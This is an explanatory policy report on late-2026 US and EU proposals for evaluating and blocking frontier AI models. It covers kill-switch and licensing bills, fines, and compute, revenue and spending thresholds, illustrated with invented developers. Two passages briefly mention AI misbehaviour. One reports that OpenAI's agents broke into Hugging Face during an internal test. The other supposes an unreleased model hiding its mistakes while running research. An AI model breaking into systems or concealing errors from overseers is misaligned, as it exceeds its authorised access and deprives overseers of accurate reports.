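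The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would give the Homeland Security Department a similar power that does not depend on an evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that developers would have to report certain incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that break-in. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the break-in began during an internal test. It also applies only to systems offered to outsiders, and the break-in involved an unreleased model.

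### Permission before release

Proposals became stricter in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, create a power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In September, opponents in the Senate blocked another bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release.

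By early December, according to Hashim and colleagues, three further proposals would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the evaluating.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
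- Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would keep the IVOs and set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

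Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026), developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have the same kind of access as employees. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Amodei also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

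The think tank Third Way wants a compulsory review before public release, by either CAISI or private IVOs. Its paper *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessments, and that both routes would need a properly funded CAISI because someone in government has to oversee the IVOs.

Some members of Congress would go further. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to obtain a public charter. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Even a ban would need an evaluation trigger, since officials would have to decide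 which models were superintelligent.

| Proposal | What sets the duty off | Who evaluates | What the government can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 training operations | Energy Department | Nothing, if the developer took part |
| OpenAI's framework | Planned release of a frontier model | CAISI | Nothing before release |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer size, with reports twice a year | Licensed IVO | Ask a court to act |
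| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer size, with reports at least every six months | Licensed IVO | Suspend the model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident | No outside evaluation | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | IVO | Refuse permission |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Planned internal use or release | Government staff inside the company | Block the model |
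| Amodei's outline | Planned training, internal use or release | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Block the model |

The main difference between an emergency order and a licence is who has to act. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Tern could release Tern-3 unless the Secretary gathered enough evidence to stop it. Under a licensing system, Tern would have to wait until the government approved the release. If officials were busy or uncertain, the release would go ahead under the Act but be delayed under a licensing system.

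### How a power to block changes the testing

Developers start reacting to the consequences of an evaluation long before the evaluator arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer Tern is deciding how hard to look for flaws in its model Tern-3, and that a thorough search would find one that a quick search would miss. If Tern misses the flaw, there is a 50% chance that it comes to light after release and costs Tern $80 million, for an expected cost of $40 million. If Tern finds the flaw and the government can only write a confidential report about it, fixing the flaw and answering questions costs $25 million. Finding it saves Tern an expected $15 million, so a thorough search makes sense.

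If the government could hold back the model, at a cost to Tern of 60, finding the flaw would cost Tern 25 + 60 = 85, which is more than the expected cost of missing it. Tern's managers would still want to appear diligent, but they would have a financial reason to choose the quick search. For example, they might test Tern-3 only for the dangers named in the law, or use testers who are not very good at drawing out its abilities.

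Legislators can reduce this problem without giving up the power to block. They can let the outside evaluator choose the tests, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does, and punish companies that conceal results. They can also lower the cost of a finding for companies that fix the problem quickly. If a working fix reduced the cost of the holdup to 10, finding the flaw would cost Tern 35, and it would again prefer to look. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by requiring each order to state the conditions for lifting it and to describe the fix where one is possible.

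Under the July bill, an IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it reported the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the developer ignored. This gives the IVO a reason to record problems, but less reason to call a risk "imminent", which would oblige it to refer the case to the Secretary and could lead to its client losing a product. An IVO that wanted to keep the client could record a serious weakness and recommend a fix without calling the risk imminent.

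If a test has no consequences, no one has an incentive to search narrowly, but the company can ignore the result. That would matter less if customers, insurers or courts could see the result and respond. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for classified testing and gives the formal report to the company. It does not require anyone to publish the report, so most of the people who might put pressure on Tern would not know what the department had found.

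### Fines and the revenue from an early release

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part in the tests. The July FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act's penalties reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Comparable state laws instead cap the total penalty, at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP.

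If enforcement were certain and each day counted as one violation, a fine would remove the gain from breaking the rule when it exceeded the model's profit for that day. A fine of $1 million a day would deter a company whose model earns less than $365 million a year in profit. That threshold would rise to $3.65 billion for a daily fine of $10 million and $7.3 billion for one of $20 million.

A hypothetical developer has revenue of $30 billion a year, and a new model would add 10 percent, or about $8.2 million a day. Testing would take 30 days, and a successor would replace the model 12 weeks after its earliest possible release. Waiting for the test would cost about $247 million in revenue. Skipping it and paying the minimum fine of $1 million a day for all 84 days would cost $84 million. Even if only half of the revenue were profit, waiting would cost about $123 million, so breaking the law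 would still be cheaper.

In some ways, these assumptions may make breaking the law look more attractive than it is. The $1 million fine is a minimum, and the bill sets no maximum. A company caught dodging a safety test could also lose customers, and one that took part in the programme might not have to wait 30 days. But the calculation assumes that the government is certain to detect the violation and collect the fine, and a smaller chance of enforcement would make the fine a weaker deterrent.

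The same $1 million a day would be more than a third of Tern's revenue. Fixed fines take the largest share of revenue from the smallest companies they cover. The EU's maximum fine grows with the company because it is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which would be $900 million for the developer with $30 billion in revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's penalties include fines, court injunctions and prison for executives. If the developer with $30 billion in annual revenue defied an emergency order on a model that earned half of that revenue, it would take in about $41 million a day from the model and could pay a fine of $10 million a day out of that. An injunction and the risk of prison would do more to stop it.

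### Arguments over compelled testing

The SAFE draft and licensing both need a passing standard, which would be hard to write if UK AISI is right that the science of evaluation is still immature. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* offers a partial answer, which is to keep detailed technical standards out of the law and license verifiers that can update their methods. The Commerce Department would still have to judge whether those methods were good enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, waiting for better science might leave evaluators further behind.

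Delay is expensive for developers, as Dean Ball argued in June. Third Way replies that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. That comparison supports having a review but doesn't show how long it should take. Amodei accepts delay as part of the purpose because he wants AI progress to slow enough for safety work to keep up. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks.

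Another objection is that large companies will shape the rules to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear about AI. The tiers in the FRONTIER Act partly address this concern, since the heaviest duties would fall on roughly five of the biggest companies. Third Way also wants any vetting to be "pro-competitive". Large companies could still gain influence over the verifiers, because a few clients would provide most of their work. The July bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. It would also make verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe they failed to prevent. That might attract more firms to the work, but it would give them less reason to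 be careful.

A power to block models could also become a political weapon. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's clearance of GPT-5.6 formalized a practice of government approval for public releases. Third Way instead concludes from the events of June that a compulsory process would be better than leaving the White House to decide case by case. The July FRONTIER Act supports Third Way's position by requiring written findings, time limits, hearings and reports to Congress. But the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision and would only have to consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary also appoints. An administration that wanted to punish a company would still have to invent a catastrophic risk and defend it at a hearing, which is harder than sending an unexplained letter.

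President Trump's main objection is international competition. AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder an industry he sees as critical to that competition. Amodei shares part of this concern. He opposes a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, but he thinks the United States can slow down enough to manage the risks. How much a compulsory test would help China depends on the size of the American lead and the length of the test. A 30-day review would matter much less if the lead were a year than if it were two months.

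Lawmakers and advocates also disagree about who should write the rules. The July FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praises the bill for setting uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected to the earlier draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, saying that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's November revision moves towards Haworth's position. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would override weaker state laws but keep stronger ones.

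The bill's critics also doubt that the government could run the system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes this complaint, and the July text supports it. The bill creates the under secretary's post in a single definition, and the office's only funding is fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for safety frameworks and verifiers. Very large developers would then have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable licence. Compulsory verification could therefore begin about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if licensing was slow.

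### Why developers ask for mandates

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and Amodei's outline followed in November. Frontier developers have several reasons to prefer a law to the current arrangement, even though companies do not usually ask the government for permission to sell their products.

A mandate spreads the cost of testing across competitors. In the earlier invented example, suppose $4 million of the $5 million that Tern lost to delay came from customers switching to a rival during the wait. If the law made every rival wait as long, Tern would lose only $1 million. Anthropic's six-week delay is a real case of the same problem, because the company bears the cost while its rivals can keep training. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) makes a similar point about independent monitors inside AI companies, arguing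 that it will take legislation to require them at every company.

A single federal rule would also spare developers from following a growing number of state laws, which helps explain the appeal of a bill that overrides the states. After the export controls on Fable 5, developers also have reason to want a law that specifies when officials can intervene. OpenAI's framework would protect companies especially well against an indefinite delay, since CAISI could not block a model and would lose its chance to test one before release if it missed the deadline.

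A company that asks for regulation may want weak regulation, so the terms it proposes are more informative than the request. Amodei's outline would let the government block Anthropic's models and could slow the company's research. OpenAI's June framework would do neither, though it would keep companies exposed to lawsuits. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts thought even Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous developments. Sacks's suspicion does not depend on whether Amodei sincerely fears the technology, because large developers can afford compliance staff more easily than new entrants can.

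### Where Congress stands in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other committee, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The AI Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November, wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next Congress.

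The newer proposals are less advanced. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) dates from November 19, and the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft two weeks later. Trahan published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act, also on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text by November 26. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

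The November elections will change the balance of power in Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the incoming House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats do not yet agree on who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

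Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a united Democratic party would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that means about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators on top of every Democrat. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Of the three newest proposals, only the SAFE draft has any Republican sponsors, and it has one.

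## Setting the trigger by training compute or developer size

Coverage under most of the laws and bills described so far is based on training compute, the developer's size, or both. Tern's engineers can estimate Tern-3's training compute before training begins, and Tern's accountants already know how much the company earns and spends. Officials cannot know how well Tern-3 attacks computer networks until someone tests it. Compute and developer size are therefore practical measures for choosing which models to test, though neither shows whether a model is dangerous.

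### Estimating training compute

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations while the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more while the training software works out how to correct it. Training compute C is therefore about

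C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose that Tern's previous model, Tern-2, had 100 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training took

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the 10^26 in California's SB 53 and the main federal bills.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them P should be the number of active parameters. If Tern-2 had 400 billion parameters but used only 100 billion per token, putting the larger number into the formula would give four times the true figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

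For example, the Austrian regulator RTR estimated that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The formula gives the same result from Meta's published figures of 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. If Tern trained Tern-3 on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and they averaged half of that, the training run would reach 2 × 10^26 operations in about 94 days.

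The two methods can give different answers, and developers have no common standard for resolving the difference. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two open sets of guidelines for counting compute, one from an industry body and the other a draft from the Commission. The final EU guidelines let a provider use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 to train.

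### What counts towards the total

The formula covers a single training run, but developers now also train the model further on selected examples, let it practise on problems with checkable answers (reinforcement learning), and have other models write text for it to learn from. The EU generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. It treats a model that the provider changes after the first large run as the same model, even after release, so Tern could cross the threshold through updates to a product already on sale.

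The European Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. If Tern generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count all 100. It can leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, since nobody could reliably tell it apart from other public text. It can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that the new one learned from.

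The FRONTIER Act counts less compute. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the total includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification", a term the new under secretary for AI security would have 180 days to define. The summary does not mention synthetic data, and on a plain reading, generating it is not part of the training run.

That definition could decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 in one large update. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, above the bill's threshold. If the developer split the same work into ten updates, none substantial by itself, the official total could stay at 8 × 10^25. In the EU, the provider would have to count all ten updates.

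When one company modifies another's model, the EU guidelines treat the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies making small modifications should not face all of the duties. According to the guidelines, few modifications are currently large enough. The threshold spares thousands of businesses that adapt a model for customer service, but someone who retrains an open model to remove its safeguards could also stay far below it.

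### Challenging the EU's presumption

A compute threshold will cover some large models that are not very capable. A provider that contests the EU's presumption for such a model has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores or, if the model is unfinished, forecast scores.

Tern might have a good case that Tern-2 poses no systemic risk. The law's standard is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that this standard rises over time. The Commission also considers how far a model is above the compute threshold, and Tern-2 is only 20 percent above it. Tern could not rely on Tern-2's filters, since the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that a model has none.

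Tern's duties continue while the Commission considers its challenge to the presumption, so Tern has little reason to file a weak one to delay an evaluation. Even if Tern wins, it must notify the Commission again when the relevant facts change substantially.

A capable model below the threshold is covered only if the Commission designates it, under criteria that include the quality of the training data and the number of users. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given lower priority to new rules on the designation criteria.

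### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and efficiency improves g times a year, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 3.7 × 10^24 (10^26 / 27) three years later. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the capability would need about 4.6 × 10^23 (10^26 / 216). Both figures are below the EU and American thresholds. The compute needed would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about two years at the slower rate and 15 months at the faster one.

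A threefold reduction each year is close to a published estimate. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of about 5.3 and 1.8, so a sixfold yearly reduction is slightly faster than their fastest estimate. They measured performance by how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for skill at virology or hacking could fall at a different rate.

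Computation is also getting cheaper. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the computing cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million and cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that trend and a threefold annual efficiency gain both lasted three years, the same capability would cost about $1 million. A much wider range of companies could afford it, and none of them would be above either threshold.

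A compute threshold would still easily catch the most advanced models if developers kept using more compute to train them. Heim and Koessler found that the compute used in training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears could therefore keep working long after other models had reached the same capability with too little compute to trigger it. It would fail much sooner if it were meant to cover every model with that capability.

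Even the first purpose depends on the best models being the ones with the most training compute, which is not always true. In *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, which estimates the size of training runs, argued that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5 despite being generally more capable. OpenAI had concentrated on improving a smaller model after its first large training run. OpenAI did not publish the totals, but if Epoch's estimate is right, a threshold set between them would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs.

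Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes many attempts. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if Tern-2 wrote 10 million tokens while looking for a flaw in a bank's software, it would use 2 × 10^18 operations, or about one six-millionth of its training compute. Adding this to the training total would make no practical difference, even if the model found the flaw only because of the extra attempts. To account for this, a legislator would need to set a separate limit or tell evaluators how much computation to allow for each test.

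Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, opens a bigger gap. Suppose a small company called Wren trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens generated by Tern-3. Training takes 6 × 10^23 operations. If Tern-3 has 500 billion active parameters, generating the text takes another 5 × 10^24. The EU counts both if the text is not public, but the total of 5.6 × 10^24 is only about half of its threshold. The 2 × 10^26 operations used to train Tern-3 do not count. Wren's model will probably be weaker than Tern-3 overall, though it could come close in the subjects Wren focused on.

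### How many models pass each threshold

While small models become more capable, a fixed threshold also covers a growing number of large ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025), forecasts 90 percent ranges of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expected more models to be added each year than the year before.

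In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25, and a few others that outsiders believed were above it. No developer had reported a model above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25. From 30, the count would have to rise by about 21 models a year to reach the forecast's lower figure by the end of 2028, and by about 79 a year to reach the upper figure.

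The numbers for 2026 are less certain. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to cross the EU threshold in the following months. This prediction fits the forecast and might point to its upper half. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, so any public count for 2026 must rely on outside estimates. Those estimates are least reliable near a threshold, where an error of 30 percent can move a model across it.

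As more models cross the threshold, the EU's duties create more work for both developers and the AI Office. If the AI Office had to follow 200 models instead of 20 with the same staff, it would have a tenth of the time for each. The threshold also becomes less useful for identifying the leading models, since a company whose model is well behind must meet the same duties as the leaders.

European governments have mainly pressed for a higher threshold. MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, but Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an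 update.

Raising the threshold would address the growing number of covered models but make the efficiency problem worse. At 10^26, the EU would no longer automatically cover models that match an older frontier model's capability with a tenth of the compute. It would have to rely more on designating models individually, and it had given low priority to new rules for doing so. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. According to the Trahan office's summary, the under secretary could raise the bill's compute and size thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

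A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, and their median forecast was that it would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That number is manageable, but a developer would have to know the size of its rivals' largest runs to tell whether it was covered. A regulator could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing a new threshold every six months. The threshold would usually rise, so this design would also miss smaller models that gain the capabilities of older, larger ones.

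### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a crude guide to risk. More compute tends to make a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to bring new abilities, and more ability tends to bring more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They therefore recommend using compute as a first filter. A model above the threshold would face notification and evaluation, and the evaluation results would determine which safeguards it needs.

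The reasons for starting with compute are largely practical. Developers can estimate it before training, it is easy to calculate, and if a developer rents its chips, the supplier can check how many it used without seeing the model. Compute is also harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, because deliberately training with less usually produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score without giving up much useful ability.

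Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that a trigger based on a system's actual risks would be harder on small companies. Governor Newsom questioned whether a law should use cost and compute instead of those risks when he vetoed SB 1047. But finding out how risky a model is requires testing it, so without a filter every start-up might have to pay for a biological-weapons evaluation. To deal with newer methods, Transformer would add reinforcement-learning or inference compute to the threshold, or also cover models that cost more than a certain amount.

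This is a good defence of a light duty such as notification, but a weaker defence of leaving every model below the threshold unexamined. A filter is useful only if most dangerous models pass through it to the next stage, and the efficiency calculation suggests that fewer will over time. Heim and Koessler themselves expected regulators to update their thresholds and combine compute with other measures.

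Their 2024 advice to count only the first large training run is now outdated. They gave it partly because later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and at most about 14 percent, in the large models they knew of. GPT-5 showed how important later training had become. The EU's broader count is harder to calculate but will probably be a better guide to a model's ability. It also removes an incentive to move work from the first stage of training to the next.

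Compute thresholds are also hard to set for specialised models. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold for biological models, but Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense for narrow tools, such as those that predict protein structure. These tools need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and their ability depends more on the quality of their data. A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous ones could also cover many university laboratories.

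Regulators also have to trust the reported number or check it. The EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses how hard it is to verify both the training runs that developers declare and those they don't. A cloud company can confirm how many chips Tern rented. If Tern owns its data centre, an inspector would need Tern's records and have to work out which chips were training Tern-3 and which were serving customers.

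### Revenue and research spending

A trigger can avoid these calculations by covering companies instead of models. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 is easy to apply because companies already report their revenue to tax authorities and investors, and a company that earns this much can afford an audit. But the threshold misses a start-up with a powerful model and no sales.

Research spending is closer to what regulators want to know. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), Anthropic suggested covering developers with annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual research or capital spending of about $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up long before its first sale, as well as a company that spent its money on many medium-sized experiments instead of one large training run.

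A spending test is weak because "AI research" is not a standard line in a company's accounts. Tern might use the same chips to train Tern-3 in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and it could assign the cost to either. The test is also less likely to cover a company that gets the same result for half the money, even though the company's model is just as dangerous.

Fixed dollar thresholds also become outdated, but differently from compute thresholds. As the industry grows, more developers will pass $500 million in revenue even if their models have no new capabilities. A given capability also becomes cheaper to build, so more companies can reach it without spending $1 billion.

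### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that legislators should focus on the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI. They suggest that legislators could identify these companies by a measure such as total spending on AI research.

Part of the argument for a trigger based on developer size is that training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities, because models that reason at length can improve a great deal without a much larger training run. A company's total investment is more closely tied to its ability to build advanced AI, since it includes experiments, later training and the use of one model to improve another.

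They also argue that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves. Someone could steal Tern-3's weights because Tern gave too many employees access to them. Tern could let unreleased models run its own research with little supervision, or ignore an engineer who reported that one of them was hiding its mistakes. An evaluator who studied only the finished model might miss all of this. Banking regulators face a comparable problem, and examine a bank's controls and management as well as its products.

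A company-based trigger suits compliance audits. It can apply continuously, and it can cover internal deployment because the duty does not depend on a release. The July FRONTIER Act uses this trigger for its annual audits and also requires large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

A trigger based on developer size is less useful for deciding which model to test. If a law covers Tern because it spends $1.5 billion a year on research, the evaluator still has to choose among Tern-3, an unreleased Tern-4 and dozens of experimental versions. The law needs a second rule for choosing, such as the largest training run of the year or any model with access to Tern's own code. Otherwise, Tern will choose, and it may offer the model it expects to do best.

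The main gap is that these thresholds miss small companies with dangerous models. Wren might spend $100 million a year, far below any of the thresholds, and still produce a distilled model that is very good at finding software flaws. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach makes most sense if dangerous capabilities appear first at the largest companies, which gives governments time to prepare before smaller companies catch up. Frontier models have generally followed this pattern, but falling costs shorten that time.

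Foreign developers are also difficult to cover, because a regulator in Washington may not be able to inspect the accounts of a private company in Hangzhou or separate its spending from its parent's. Compute is no easier to verify when the data centre is abroad. But if a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can see the parameter count and, if they also know the number of training tokens, estimate the training compute.

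Open-weight developers are also likely to fall below a revenue threshold, because they give away the product they could have sold. The developer of an open model may earn $20 million while thousands of others earn far more by running it on their own computers. A threshold based on spending would be more likely to cover the developer if the model was expensive to build. Neither threshold would cover someone who later modified the weights at little cost.

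### Requiring both conditions or either one

Legislators who distrust both measures often combine them, and whether they write "and" or "or" greatly affects which developers are covered. The table shows four invented developers. Plover is a start-up with rich investors and nothing to sell yet, and Wren is the small company that learned from Tern-3. Revenue and research spending are annual.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Covered if above 10^26 and $500 million in revenue? | Covered if above 10^26 or $500 million in revenue? | Covered if research spending is at least $1 billion? |
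|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | 2 × 10^26 | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plover | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supermarket chain with its own chatbot | 10^24 | $40 billion | $50 million | No | Yes | No |
| Wren | 5.6 × 10^24 | $20 million | $100 million | No | No | No |

Requiring both conditions sensibly excludes the supermarket, but it also exempts Plover, which has the largest model of the four. Accepting either condition covers Plover, but also the supermarket, whose chatbot mostly recommends recipes. The spending test gives the best result here because it covers Plover but not the supermarket, though no version of the trigger covers Wren.

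Plover's training compute would put it in the lowest tier of the July FRONTIER Act. But the bill requires a safety framework and an annual audit only from developers that meet thresholds for both spending and revenue. Plover has no revenue, so it could spend $6 billion over three years without needing a framework or an audit. A company that spends $2 billion a year can afford an auditor, and the revenue test is presumably meant to protect companies that cannot afford to comply.

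Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder measure should trigger a less burdensome and less final duty. By that reasoning, an "or" test suits a requirement to notify the government, which would take the supermarket an afternoon. An "and" test is easier to justify for a six-week evaluation or a power to delay a release, as long as officials can add a company such as Plover by a separate decision.

### What each threshold encourages

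A developer can avoid a compute threshold by stopping short of it. If Plover had planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations, cutting it to 9.9 × 10^25 would avoid an evaluation and reduce compute by only 6 percent, which would hardly affect the model. Companies in other industries respond to thresholds this way. Under a compute rule, Plover could also train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, or use more computation on each answer instead of on training.

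The counting rules also create incentives. The EU doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so Tern could lower its total by publishing the text it generated. This might benefit other researchers, but it would also give competitors free training material, so Tern would do it only if avoiding the EU's duties was worth more. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would be tempted to split a large update into pieces too small to count as substantial. The under secretary could prevent this by adding up all updates over a year.

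Revenue thresholds give developers a reason to put a model in a separate company with few sales. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together and looks back over 36 months, so a developer could not escape by creating a subsidiary or having one bad year. A developer near the threshold could still delay a product launch to stay below it. If it kept using the model internally in the meantime, the rule would have encouraged the kind of use that is hardest for outsiders to see.

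The easiest way to avoid a spending threshold is to relabel costs. Tern could record its chips as equipment for serving customers, or buy finished training data from a contractor instead of paying its own researchers to make it. A broad definition that includes chips, cloud services and contractors would make this harder, but it would also cover some companies that mainly run other people's models. Worse, Tern could cut its safety research because those salaries count towards the $1 billion. Legislators can avoid that by excluding safety work from the total, if they accept that auditors will argue about which costs to exclude.

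## Setting the trigger by tested capability

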